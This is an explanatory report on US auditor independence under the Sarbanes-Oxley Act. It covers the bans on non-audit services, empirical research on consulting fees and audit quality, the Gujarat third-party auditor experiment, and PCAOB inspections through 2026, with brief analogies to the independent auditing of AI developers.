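### What auditors could still sell

Any service not on the list remained legal if the audit committee approved it in advance. The most important was tax work, which audit firms had done for their clients since before Congress wrote the securities laws in the 1930s. The SEC argued that tax work was different from other services because the tax laws are detailed and the Internal Revenue Service can examine any return. Some commenters wanted a complete ban, while others said auditors who handled a company's taxes did better audits. The SEC let auditors continue to prepare returns, plan clients' taxes and give tax advice.

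This was a large concession, because a company's tax bill appears in its accounts, and an auditor who helped plan the company's taxes may later judge a number that the auditor's own advice produced. The SEC dealt with the worst cases by telling audit committees to look closely at any deal the auditor had recommended that might have no purpose except avoiding tax. It also barred auditors from representing clients in tax court, though according to Mondaq they may still represent a client while the Internal Revenue Service is examining its return.

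The audit committee can approve each service separately or adopt a policy that describes in detail which services the auditor may provide. It can let one or more independent directors approve services between meetings, but it can't leave the decision to management.

A small exception, which doesn't apply to banned services, covers non-audit services that the committee didn't approve in advance. Together they must come to no more than 5 percent of what the company pays its auditor that year. The company must also have failed to recognize them as non-audit services when it ordered them, and the committee must approve them before the audit ends. The exception therefore covers honest mistakes but doesn't help a company that plans to avoid approval.

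The SEC's *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence* (2003) lists four headings under which companies must publish what they pay their auditor: audit, audit-related, tax and other services. Companies must give figures for two years, up from one under the 2000 rule, and explain how the audit committee approves these services. Neither Congress nor the SEC limited the total fees.

An auditor can also lose its independence by providing a service that the rules don't list. The SEC's general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't judge impartially. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) pointed out that the SEC left this test unchanged when it later loosened the rules.

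The new rules did not clearly close the gap that Enron exposed. In its 2003 release, the SEC considered a company that pays its auditor for advice on how to account for a proposed deal. The SEC called this a non-audit service, which the audit committee must approve, but it is not one of the banned services. This suggests that Andersen might still have been able to sell Enron at least some of its advice on the LJM and Chewco partnerships. Enron's audit committee would have had to approve, and it probably would have, because its chairman thought the company benefited from Andersen's early involvement. The SEC could have objected under the general test, but only if it had learned what the advice was.

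All these restrictions apply only to companies the firm audits. A firm can audit one airline and design the accounting system of its competitor. According to SEC figures, roughly four-fifths of the largest firms' consulting revenue in 1999 came from companies they didn't audit, so the ban would not have affected that revenue.

According to the SEC staff, a firm that provided an otherwise banned service, such as a valuation, may still become the company's auditor if the work concerned only an earlier year that another firm audited and was finished before the new appointment. But the firm may not take over the audit if it helped design a financial system that the company starts using in the year to be audited.

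### Who hires the auditor, and what its partners earn

Until 2002 a company's managers usually chose the audit firm, negotiated its fee and bought its other services. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the audit committee direct responsibility for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling its disagreements with management. Committee members must be directors who take no consulting or advisory fees from the company. Stock exchanges enforce these rules by refusing to list companies that don't comply.

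The company still pays the auditor, but managers who dislike an audit opinion no longer have the formal power to replace the firm that wrote it. How much this protects the auditor depends on the directors, and Enron's directors had been satisfied with Andersen.

Enron's directors also said that Andersen had never objected to a particular transaction. Section 204 requires the auditor to tell the audit committee about the company's most important accounting policies, any alternative treatments it has discussed with management, and which treatment it prefers. The SEC quoted the investor Warren Buffett, who said the committee's function was to "hold the auditor's feet to the fire" and suggested asking auditors whether they would have prepared the accounts differently if the job had been theirs alone. Under Section 204, a dispute like the one over the Raptors should reach the committee if the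 auditor has raised it with management.

The SEC added a rule on pay that Congress had not requested. An audit firm loses its independence if a senior partner on the audit is paid for selling other services to that client. The SEC first proposed a broader ban, but firms objected that it would stop partners from sharing in the whole firm's profits, some of which come from consulting.

The final version is much weaker than it sounds. A firm can't pay an audit partner a commission on a consulting sale, but audit partners may share in the firm's overall profits, and tax partners may earn bonuses for selling tax services to companies whose audits they assist with. Under a footnote in the SEC's release, a firm evaluating an audit partner may also consider how well the partner managed the client relationship, "including the provision of non-audit services", and whether the partner met explicit sales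 goals.

The rule also does not address the audit fee itself. It still allows a partner to earn more for selling audits, so it would not have removed David Duncan's reasons for keeping Enron as a client.

### Changing partners and changing jobs

Partner rotation means replacing the person in charge of an audit while keeping the same audit firm. Section 203 requires the lead partner and the second partner who reviews the audit to rotate off after five years, and the SEC's rules bar both from returning to that client for another five. The profession's own earlier rule let a lead partner serve for seven years and return after two.

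Rotation is meant to bring in a newcomer who takes a fresh look at judgments the previous partner had grown used to, but the newcomer also knows less about the company. The SEC first proposed to rotate most partners on an audit, but PricewaterhouseCoopers replied that for one multinational client this would mean replacing 181 partners in 88 countries. Under the final rule, other senior partners can spend seven years on an audit and must then take two years off from it. The rule covers those who work on the parent company's audit and those who lead the audit of a subsidiary with at least a fifth of the group's assets or revenue.

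Technical experts at a firm's head office don't have to rotate, because they advise the audit team without getting close to the client. Carl Bass, whom Andersen removed from Enron work, was one of these experts. Very small firms are exempt from the rules on rotation and pay if the PCAOB reviews their audits at least every three years. Congress ordered a study on whether to require rotation of whole firms.

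A cooling-off period is a required wait before someone moves between an evaluator and the organization it evaluates. Section 206 sets it at one year for auditors who become a client's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer. Without a wait, an auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the people who could offer it. A former auditor who takes the job also knows how the audit team works and may have friends on it.

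The SEC extended the rule to anyone who oversees the company's financial reporting, including directors. It covers every member of the audit team who worked more than ten hours on the audit, and the two most senior partners regardless of their hours. A violation bars the audit firm from auditing the company.

The wait can be much longer than a year, because the firm must first complete one full annual audit without that person. In the SEC's example, an auditor who last worked for a company on March 24, 2003, could not take a senior finance post there until March 11, 2005. The SEC made exceptions for mergers, which can turn a harmless job move into a conflict, and for rare emergencies. An auditor could join the client at any time in a job unrelated to financial reporting.

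### Executives who vouch for their own accounts

Section 302 of the Act also requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material false statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the internal controls, and must tell the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in them and any fraud by managers.

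Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting every year and publish its conclusion. The outside auditor must then examine and report on that assessment. This made the ban on designing financial systems more important, because an auditor that had built a client's controls would be reporting publicly on its own work.

Congress left the assessment with management, presumably because managers know their own company best, and required an independent firm to check the result. This suggests that an AI developer's assessment of its own model is a reasonable place to start, and that the weakness is the lack of a mandatory independent check. The Act was written for financial reporting, so applying it to AI is an inference.

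### One client and three requests

Suppose an accounting firm audits a publicly traded supermarket chain. The chain also asks the firm for a new accounting system, tax advice and a team to run its internal audit.

The firm must refuse to build the accounting system, because it would then have to audit figures that its own system produced. This holds even if the audit committee approves or the firm offers to build the system only for a small subsidiary. The chain can hire another company to do the work, and the firm may advise that company on which controls the system needs. If the chain also wanted software to monitor the temperature of its delivery trucks, the firm could supply it with the committee's approval, so long as the data didn't feed into the accounts.

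The firm can give the tax advice if the audit committee approves it first, and the chain must publish the fee under the tax heading. The 5 percent exception to prior approval doesn't apply, because everyone knew from the beginning that this was a non-audit service. The firm may also sell the chain its software for preparing tax returns. But the SEC staff would not let it sell an extra module that calculates the tax figures for the financial statements, because that module would count as a financial information system. If the chain later fights the Internal Revenue Service in tax court, the firm can't represent it.

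The firm also could not supply the internal audit team if that team would check accounting controls. It could send people to review how safely the warehouses operate, which has no bearing on the accounts. It could also test a particular control once, if management decides what to test and the audit committee approves.

If the firm accepted the banned work anyway, Section 208 would prohibit it from issuing the audit report. The SEC staff say this cannot be fixed afterward, so if the chain later had to correct that year's accounts, a different firm would have to audit them again. The chain could still buy all three services from one firm, as long as it hired another to do the audit.

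## Whether consulting sales biased audits: the research from 2002 on

After the SEC's disclosure rule took effect in February 2001, researchers could compare thousands of companies to see whether consulting fees generally bias audits. American companies had published what they paid their auditors for other services only once before, for 1978 to 1980. Most of the new studies found little sign that companies that bought more from their auditors got worse audits. Experiments have given clearer results on a different question, which is what happens when the party being judged picks and pays the judge.

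### How researchers measure the quality of an audit

Researchers can't watch an auditor decide whether to accept a doubtful figure, so they look for evidence of the decision in the published accounts, and every kind of evidence they use can be misleading.

The most common measure uses accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations brought in. Suppose a furniture maker reports a profit of $50 million but took in only $38 million in cash. The other $12 million is accruals, such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet. A statistical model of the industry might predict accruals of $9 million. Researchers call the remaining $3 million discretionary or abnormal, and treat it as a hint that managers adjusted the profit and the auditor let them. But it could also have an innocent cause, such as unusually high December sales that customers hadn't paid for by the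 end of the year.

Another measure uses stock analysts' published forecasts of profit per share. Managers hate to miss a forecast by even a cent, because the share price can fall sharply. If companies that pay their auditors heavily meet the forecast exactly or beat it by a cent unusually often, some of them have probably adjusted their profits to do so. However, a company can also meet a forecast by persuading analysts to lower it, which has nothing to do with the auditor.

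Restatements are more direct evidence. A company restates its accounts when it publicly corrects figures it has published, so something in the original was wrong. But this measure counts only the errors that someone finds, so an auditor who helped hide an error for good would have a clean record on this measure.

Researchers also study going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers dread these warnings, so an auditor who issues one has resisted pressure. But the measure works only for companies in financial trouble. Auditors may also be stricter about these warnings than about anything else, since investors are likely to sue when a company fails and its auditor gave no warning.

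All of these measures concern independence in fact. Researchers study independence in appearance by looking at how investors react, for example whether a share price moves less on good profit news when the auditor also sells the company a lot of consulting.

The auditor's dependence on the client is just as hard to measure. Many studies use the fee ratio, which is non-audit fees divided by all the fees a company pays its auditor. Ghosh et al. (2009) pointed out that economic theory suggests a different measure, the client's share of the audit firm's total revenue. A company that pays $40,000 for its audit and $60,000 for consulting has a higher fee ratio than one that pays $30 million and $20 million, but the second company has far more influence over a large audit firm, which would hardly miss the first one's fees. Even the firm's total revenue may be the wrong comparison, because Enron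 mattered much more to David Duncan's Houston office than to Andersen as a whole.

### The 2002 study that found a link

The modern argument starts with a 2002 study by Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, they used the fee disclosures of 3,074 non-financial companies that filed between February 5 and June 15, 2001. More than 95 percent of these companies had bought non-audit services from their auditor, and these services made up about half of what the average company paid the auditor. The SEC had believed that only about a quarter of audit clients bought such services. The gap is probably partly due to the SEC's figure covering consulting, while non-audit services also include tax work.

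Some companies had paid their auditors many times more for other services than for the audit. The telephone company Sprint paid Ernst & Young $2.5 million for its audit and $63.8 million for other work, according to an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2001).

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies with high non-audit fees were less likely to fall just short of analysts' forecasts and more likely to meet them or beat them by a cent. When they ranked companies by fee ratio, a typical company's chance of meeting the forecast or beating it by a cent was 8 percent higher in the top quarter than in the bottom. Companies that bought more non-audit services also tended to have larger discretionary accruals.

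In a third test, however, companies with high non-audit fees were no more likely to report a slight increase over the previous year's profit. Nelson suggested that investors at the time cared mainly about analysts' forecasts. She may be right, but she offered this explanation after seeing the result. An earlier draft, which Stanford GSB described in August 2001, used more than 4,000 companies and also reported a link with the previous year's profit, but that link had disappeared by the time the study was published.

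In the draft, the researchers also reported that the share prices of the quarter of companies with the highest non-audit fees fell by 0.4 percent on the day they filed their disclosures. Nelson and her colleagues later called this kind of result "modest evidence" that investors saw a risk.

Nelson told the MIT Sloan Management Review that her study couldn't rule out that auditors learn useful things from providing other services, and she did not claim that these services always harm an audit. In 2001 she thought the best remedy was full disclosure, which the SEC already required, and she did not call for a ban.

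In *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged the 2002 study by repeating its tests with an accruals model that adjusted for each company's performance. A company that is doing unusually well can have large accruals for honest reasons. With this adjustment, their accruals results differed from those of the 2002 study. Their share price results also differed, and they found no statistically significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts.

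Whether researchers found a link between consulting sales and biased audits depended on how they defined a suspicious accrual. That is a bad sign for any finding, though it doesn't prove that the link was false. If consulting had badly corrupted the typical audit, the effect should have been visible under both definitions.

### Warnings that a company may fail

Studying failure warnings avoids having to choose an accruals model, because an auditor either issues a warning or doesn't. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between the auditor's willingness to warn and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. The result held when they allowed for fees and warnings influencing each other.

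*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* examined manufacturers in financial trouble and also found that non-audit fees made no significant difference to whether a company got a warning. But companies that paid more for the audit itself were more likely to get one, probably because auditors do more work on a shaky company and charge more for it. If large audit fees bought silence, those companies should have been less likely to get a warning.

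Lim and Tan (2008), in *Non-audit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, suspected that these averages combined two groups of auditors. They studied 1,692 yearly records of distressed companies from 2000 and 2001, and separated auditors who specialized in the client's industry from those who didn't. Specialists were more likely to issue a warning when they sold more non-audit services, while the amount sold made no difference among the other auditors.

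Lim and Tan thought specialists had more reputation to lose in their industry and were better at using what they learned from the extra work, a benefit researchers call knowledge spillover. For instance, an auditor who has advised a steel company on its inventory system may know better where its stock figures could go wrong. But in a larger sample of 4,943 records, specialization made no difference to the link between fees and accruals.

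### Restatements, and the surprising result for taxes

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, came closest to testing the bans themselves, because they had separate figures for different kinds of service, obtained from audit firms under confidentiality agreements. According to their letter to the SEC (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2003), they matched each company that had restated its accounts between 1995 and 2000 with a company of similar size that had the same auditor, was in the same industry and had not restated. When they wrote the letter, they had 382 records from companies that restated and 443 from companies that didn't.

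If auditors go easy on their own work, companies that bought accounting systems or internal audits from them should have restated their accounts more often. Kinney and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of this for either service, both of which Congress had banned in 2002. They did find more restatements among companies that paid more for "unspecified" services, a leftover category that, according to Lim and Tan, made up only 4.6 percent of total fees.

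Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor restated their accounts less often, and larger companies accounted for most of this result. This may be because an auditor who prepares a company's tax return learns things that help catch errors in its accounts, or because careful companies prefer to have one firm do both jobs. The researchers didn't know which tax services the companies had bought, so they couldn't say what caused the pattern.

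The researchers sent the SEC their preliminary findings on January 7, 2003, two weeks before it voted on its new rules, and argued that restricting tax services would be premature. The SEC left most tax work legal but gave other reasons.

The finding on accounting systems is weaker than it looks. Only about 5 percent of public companies bought such systems from their auditor by the late 1990s, according to *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality* (Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2013), which takes the figure from the 2004 study. With so few buyers, a study could easily miss a moderate effect. And if an audit firm overlooked a flaw in a system it had sold, the flaw would have led to a restatement only if someone else later found it.

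Koh and colleagues studied the earlier disclosures from 1978 to 1980, when information systems were the largest non-audit service in their sample. Audit firms were competing fiercely on price, and auditors worked closely with consultants, so the temptation to please clients should have been strong. Yet companies that bought more systems work had smaller discretionary accruals and were less likely to report the small positive surprises that suggest managers have adjusted the figures. Share prices responded more strongly to the profits of companies that bought more non-audit services, so investors seem to have trusted those profits more.

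The SEC stopped requiring the disclosures in 1982. If publicity had been keeping auditors honest, accounts should have become worse afterwards, but Koh and colleagues found no decline. They acknowledged that companies that wanted good accounts might have been more likely to buy systems from their auditor.

### Contracts the auditor still hopes to win

Most of these studies compare fees and accounts from the same year. But an auditor has more reason to please a client when it hopes to win next year's consulting contract than when it has already finished one. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Non-audit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, tested this with data from before the 2002 Act, when many firms rewarded audit partners for increasing sales.

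Researchers looked at companies that bought relatively little from their auditor in one year and then bought more in the next. In the first year, while the auditor could still hope for those sales, these companies showed more signs of having adjusted their profits. They had larger discretionary accruals, even after allowing for the company's performance, and more signs of classification shifting, in which a company moves ordinary running costs into a category that investors tend to ignore, such as one-time charges. The effect was strongest where managers had the most reason to make profits look better.

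This is the best statistical evidence that consulting sales did harm. It fits what is known about partners' pay and helps explain why earlier studies found so little. It isn't conclusive, because a company that is stretching its accounts may also be heading for problems that make it buy more advice the following year. The same pattern would then appear even if the auditor had never thought about future sales.

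Enron only partly fits the pattern, because it already bought a great deal from Andersen. But the partners who decided in February 2001 to keep it as a client expected the fees it paid to almost double.

### Romano's case against the bans

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known attack on the bans in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She argued that Congress had passed old proposals in a panic as the stock market fell and an election approached. Audit firms and companies would normally have pushed back, but the Enron and Andersen scandals had left them too weak politically. She thought legislators had overlooked or ignored research suggesting that the measures wouldn't work.

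Romano's evidence on consulting was a count of 25 studies. Nineteen gave no support to the idea that non-audit services made audits worse, and a few of those suggested that the services made audits better. In discussing research on audit committees, Romano also pointed out that about one test in twenty will show an effect by chance where none exists, so a few studies that find an effect shouldn't outweigh many that don't.

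She wanted to make the bans optional, so that each company could decide which services to buy from its auditor. She also wanted Congress to review laws passed in an emergency after a set period.

*Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* (Spence and Prentice, 2007) challenged what had become the accepted view among the Act's critics. The research itself also gives several reasons to be cautious about Romano's count.

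One limitation is that the 25 studies overlapped too much to count as separate pieces of evidence. As Romano noted, the new disclosures began with the 2000 financial year, so many researchers were examining the same companies in the same year or two. If those years were unusual, or if accruals are a poor measure of bias, many of the studies share the same problem. Lim and Tan suggested that the usual measures might be too imprecise to detect real harm.

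Her complaint that Congress ignored the literature is also only partly fair. Some research predated Enron, but Ashbaugh and colleagues did not publish their challenge until 2003, and Kinney and colleagues did not publish their study of restatements until 2004. In the summer of 2002, the only prominent study using the new fee data had found a link.

Most important, studies of fees test only part of the reason for the bans. Romano described the bans' purpose as removing the temptation of high fees. But the SEC based its rules largely on the principles that auditors shouldn't audit their own work or act as management, whatever the size of the fee. A study of total non-audit fees can't show whether auditors are lenient about bookkeeping they did themselves. Kinney and colleagues came closest to testing for this kind of leniency, though in two other banned services, and they didn't find the harm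 that Congress expected.

*Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?*, a review of about 40 years of research, found "no smoking gun evidence" linking these services to failed audits. But it also found that they could damage the appearance of independence, and that companies paying their auditors large non-audit fees had significantly lower share prices. Even if investors' worries were unfounded, this is a reasonable argument for disclosure. It is a weaker argument for a ban, because a company can avoid the penalty by hiring another firm for the non-audit work.

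Romano was right that there was little evidence in 2005 of harm from consulting fees, and there is still too little to justify the confidence of the bans' supporters. That doesn't show the bans were useless, because the studies mostly measured audits from before the bans, when the worst combinations of services were rare.

### What newer studies have added

Recent work has not settled the question. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange studied Australian companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were less likely to warn that the company might fail. This contradicts the early American results. But fewer warnings could mean either that auditors were lenient or that they knew their clients better and raised fewer false alarms.

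Other researchers have studied what it costs companies to stop buying non-audit services from their auditor. A study of thousands of American public companies, described in CPA Practice Advisor (2020), found that those that moved their tax work elsewhere paid more tax until the new adviser had learned the business. Professor Cook of Texas Tech University said the costs were short-lived but large, and would be a pure waste if the change did nothing for the auditor's independence. That judgment depends on whether independence improved and on whose losses are counted, since the extra tax is a loss to shareholders but not to the public treasury.

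Other research examines opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who is likely to approve its accounts. A study of distressed American companies, reported by the American Accounting Association, found that most of them did this. It made them less likely to receive a failure warning, while misstatements in their accounts increased. A company can shop for opinions without a consulting contract, as long as it can choose its auditor.

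### Experiments on bias without consulting fees

In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore drew on psychology to argue that most bad audits come from honest people who don't notice their own bias, rather than from corrupt ones. The SEC had cited research on this kind of bias in 2000, but experiments by Bazerman, Moore and colleagues applied it to auditing.

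In one experiment, researchers gave people the same information about a fictional company for sale and assigned them to act as either the buyer's auditor or the seller's. The sellers' auditors valued the company about 30 percent higher than the buyers' auditors did. That might have been a negotiating tactic, so the researchers then asked for each person's honest private estimate and offered a reward for accuracy. The gap remained, so the participants seem to have believed the figures that favored their side.

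The researchers also gave professional auditors ambiguous accounting problems. The auditors were more likely to accept a company's treatment when they imagined that the company had hired them than when they imagined working for an outsider. None of them stood to earn anything from the imaginary company.

Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman published a fuller account in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). They concluded that because people believe their own biased judgments, policies that treat bias as a deliberate choice will miss much of it. Threatening to punish auditors for lying does little if they think they are telling the truth.

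Bazerman and his coauthors concluded that banning consulting wasn't enough. They also wanted fixed contracts during which a company couldn't dismiss its auditor.

But these experiments leave out much of what restrains a real auditor. The participants had no colleagues checking their work and no reputation or lawsuit to worry about. They spent perhaps an hour on the task, whereas auditors spend months examining invoices. The experiments show that being on one side can bias a person's judgment when the facts are ambiguous, but not how often this changes a published audit.

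### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence from real audits comes from pollution control rather than accounting. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as American companies do for financial audits. The fee was often less than the cost of a proper inspection, so some auditors presumably filed reports without inspecting the factory.

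The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. They left about half under the old system, and changed several things for the rest:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, not from the factory
- independent engineers went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

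The engineers also measured pollution at factories under the old system, so the researchers could check the auditors' reports there. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, much as companies in the American studies reported earnings just above a forecast.

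Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems at once, so it didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The reform changed the auditors' reports and then led the factories to reduce their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary from one factory to another. The worst polluters made the largest reductions.

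The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the treated factories got all of them together. No group had auditors who were assigned at random but still paid by the factory, or who were paid centrally but without the repeat visits. Perhaps auditors became honest because the factory could no longer dismiss them, but they might equally have feared that an engineer would catch them, or finally had enough money to do the work. The repeat visits alone may explain much of the improvement. Public inspection of audit firms, the next development in financial auditing, relied on a similar kind of checking.

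Gujarat's old system was also far more corrupt than American auditing. Few accountants would claim that auditors knowingly approve false accounts at most large American companies. A dust reading is easier to check than an estimate of how many customers won't pay their bills. The experiment shows how corrupt auditing can become when a company controls its auditor and nobody checks the work, but its figures don't apply to American companies.

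### Extra sales, or being hired by the party judged?

The evidence that audits are harmed by letting clients choose and pay their auditors is stronger than the evidence that they are harmed by auditors selling clients other services. The evidence against these sales is mainly an accruals result that changed with the method and the 2014 study of contracts that auditors still hoped to win. Several other studies found no harm, and three found possible benefits. The experiments on bias, the study of opinion shopping and the evidence from factories in Gujarat support the case against letting clients choose their auditors.

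Some American results seem to point the other way. DeFond and colleagues found that companies paying higher audit fees were no less likely to get a failure warning, and the study of troubled manufacturers found that such companies were more likely to get one. But all these companies chose and paid their auditors. If that arrangement makes every auditor a little too lenient, comparing one client with another won't reveal it. Researchers would need a group of companies whose auditors someone else had chosen, and there was no such group among American public companies.

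In 2002 Congress let companies keep choosing their own auditors, but gave the choice to a committee of each company's directors. The evidence is strongest against this arrangement, but it comes from role-playing experiments and audits of smokestack pollution. None of these studies tested a change in who hires the auditor on actual American financial audits.

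## The audit oversight board, from 2003 to its cutbacks in 2026

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also set up a public body to check auditors' work, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which began operating in 2003. It registers the firms that audit public companies, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations.

### When audit firms reviewed one another

Before 2002, the large American audit firms inspected each other under a system the profession set up in 1977. Every three years, each firm had another firm review its quality controls. A private panel called the Public Oversight Board oversaw these reviews. The profession paid for the panel, which could not punish anyone.

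Reviewers had little reason to be harsh, since a competitor would soon review their own firms. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte published a review that gave Andersen a passing report. Later that month, the Public Oversight Board voted to dissolve itself. Its members objected that SEC chairman Harvey Pitt, a former lawyer for the accounting lobby, had planned a replacement without consulting them.

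### Who appoints the board, and who pays for it

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members. Under the Act, exactly two must be accountants by profession. An accountant who becomes chair must have been out of practice for at least five years. Members can't take money from an audit firm, apart from fixed retirement payments.

The board's money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on public companies, brokers and dealers. The fee totaled $306.0 million for 2026, of which public companies owed $280.3 million, according to the SEC (2026). Audit firms pay only small charges for registering and filing reports, so an audit firm can't threaten the board's income the way a client can threaten its auditor's.

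The SEC can threaten the board's independence, however. The agency must approve the board's standards and budget before they take effect, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*. The Act originally let the SEC remove board members only for good cause, but in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) the Supreme Court held that this shielded them too much from the president's control. Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss them at will, and it replaced most or all of the board in 2018 and again from 2021, under chairmen appointed by presidents of different parties.

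Congress made the board financially independent of the firms it inspects, but not of the administration in office. Anyone proposing a similar board for AI auditors, as several writers have, would have to decide whether to accept the same trade-off.

### One inspection, from selection to report

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (PCAOB, 2026) describes a recent inspection.

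Inspectors chose 64 of KPMG's audits, mostly of 2024 accounts. They picked 48 because the company or the audit suggested a higher risk of error, and 12 at random so that no partner could rule out being inspected. A separate team picked the other four to look at current topics, such as audit work that KPMG had sent to service centers abroad.

The inspectors then read parts of the working papers, in which auditors record what they tested and why they reached their conclusions. They usually concentrate on the hardest areas. They looked at revenue in 43 of the audits and at inventory in 20, and asked whether the evidence on file was enough to support the opinion.

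Inspectors review an audit without repeating it. They see what the auditor kept and what the company published, but have no direct access to the company's managers or ledgers, so their check is weaker than the engineers' repeat visits in the Gujarat experiment. An inspector who reads that an auditor counted 4,000 tires in a warehouse can ask whether that sample was large enough, but can't go and count the tires.

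The firm sees a draft of its inspection report and has 30 days to dispute the findings, after which the board can change the report. Once the board issues the final version, the firm has up to 30 more days to ask the SEC to review it, though the SEC may decline. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a commentary published by Columbia Law School on its CLS Blue Sky Blog, sets out these rights of appeal, all of which operate in private.

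The published part of the report has three lists. Part I.A covers the most serious deficiencies, in which the firm signed an opinion without enough evidence for it. Part I.B covers other breaches of the standards, such as failing to keep documents. Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the independence rules. The most common at KPMG concerned financial ties, business ties and services that needed the audit committee's prior approval. The report identifies each client by a letter instead of its name. KPMG had not properly tested the revenue of "Issuer A", an industrial company, but investors in that company can't tell from the report that it is the one described.

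Part II contains any criticism of the firm's quality control, meaning its system for training, supervising and checking its own auditors. The Act keeps this part secret for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction. The threat of publication is supposed to make firms act quickly, and the board sometimes carries it out. On September 1, 2026, the PCAOB (2026) published withheld parts of two earlier reports because the problems remained after a year. But a company choosing an auditor would probably most like to know about weaknesses that affect every audit the firm performs, and outsiders are least likely to see this part of the report.

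### What the deficiency rates mean

Eight of the 64 KPMG audits had Part I.A deficiencies, a rate of 13 percent. This rate is the usual measure for comparing firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms over three years of inspections.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
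| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the American stock market's value. Their combined rate was 26 percent in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025.

Smaller firms have higher rates of faulty audits. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found faults in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. At eight mid-sized firms, inspectors found problems in about half the 2024 audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Among audits of brokerage firms, 66 percent of those inspected in 2025 had faults, down from more than 75 percent the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority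 of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

A deficiency means that the auditor had not done enough work to justify the opinion, but the opinion may still have been right. Deficiency rates of a third or a half therefore do not show that the same share of American companies publish false accounts. None of KPMG's eight deficient audits in 2025 turned out to have an incorrect opinion. Of its 28 deficient audits in the two previous years, the report mentions two after which the audited company corrected a misstatement by adjusting its earlier figures. An audit that passes inspection may also be wrong in an area that the inspectors did not review.

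The rates also overstate how often a typical audit is deficient, because inspectors choose many of the audits they review for risk. All eight of KPMG's deficient audits were among the 48 chosen that way. Inspectors found nothing serious in the other 16, but those are too few to estimate a rate for the whole firm. People compare results between firms and from year to year because they have few other measures. The board warns that such results aren't necessarily comparable, and *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, an explanation from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's policy group, repeats the warning.

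### Do inspections make audits better?

Falling deficiency rates can't show whether inspections improve audits, since auditors may just be learning which papers inspectors like to see. Researchers needed to compare auditors who faced inspection with similar auditors who did not. The PCAOB also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but for years some countries, including China, refused to let its inspectors in, which unintentionally made this comparison possible.

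In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of having adjusted their profits. The two groups of auditors had not differed in these ways before inspections began, which makes it harder to attribute the result to national habits.

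Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox studied how American auditors responded to bad inspection reports in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017). When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on its clients' controls. It issued more of these opinions to clients whose accounts contained misstatements, which suggests it was finding real problems, not just protecting itself. Audit fees also rose, so clients paid for some of the improvement.

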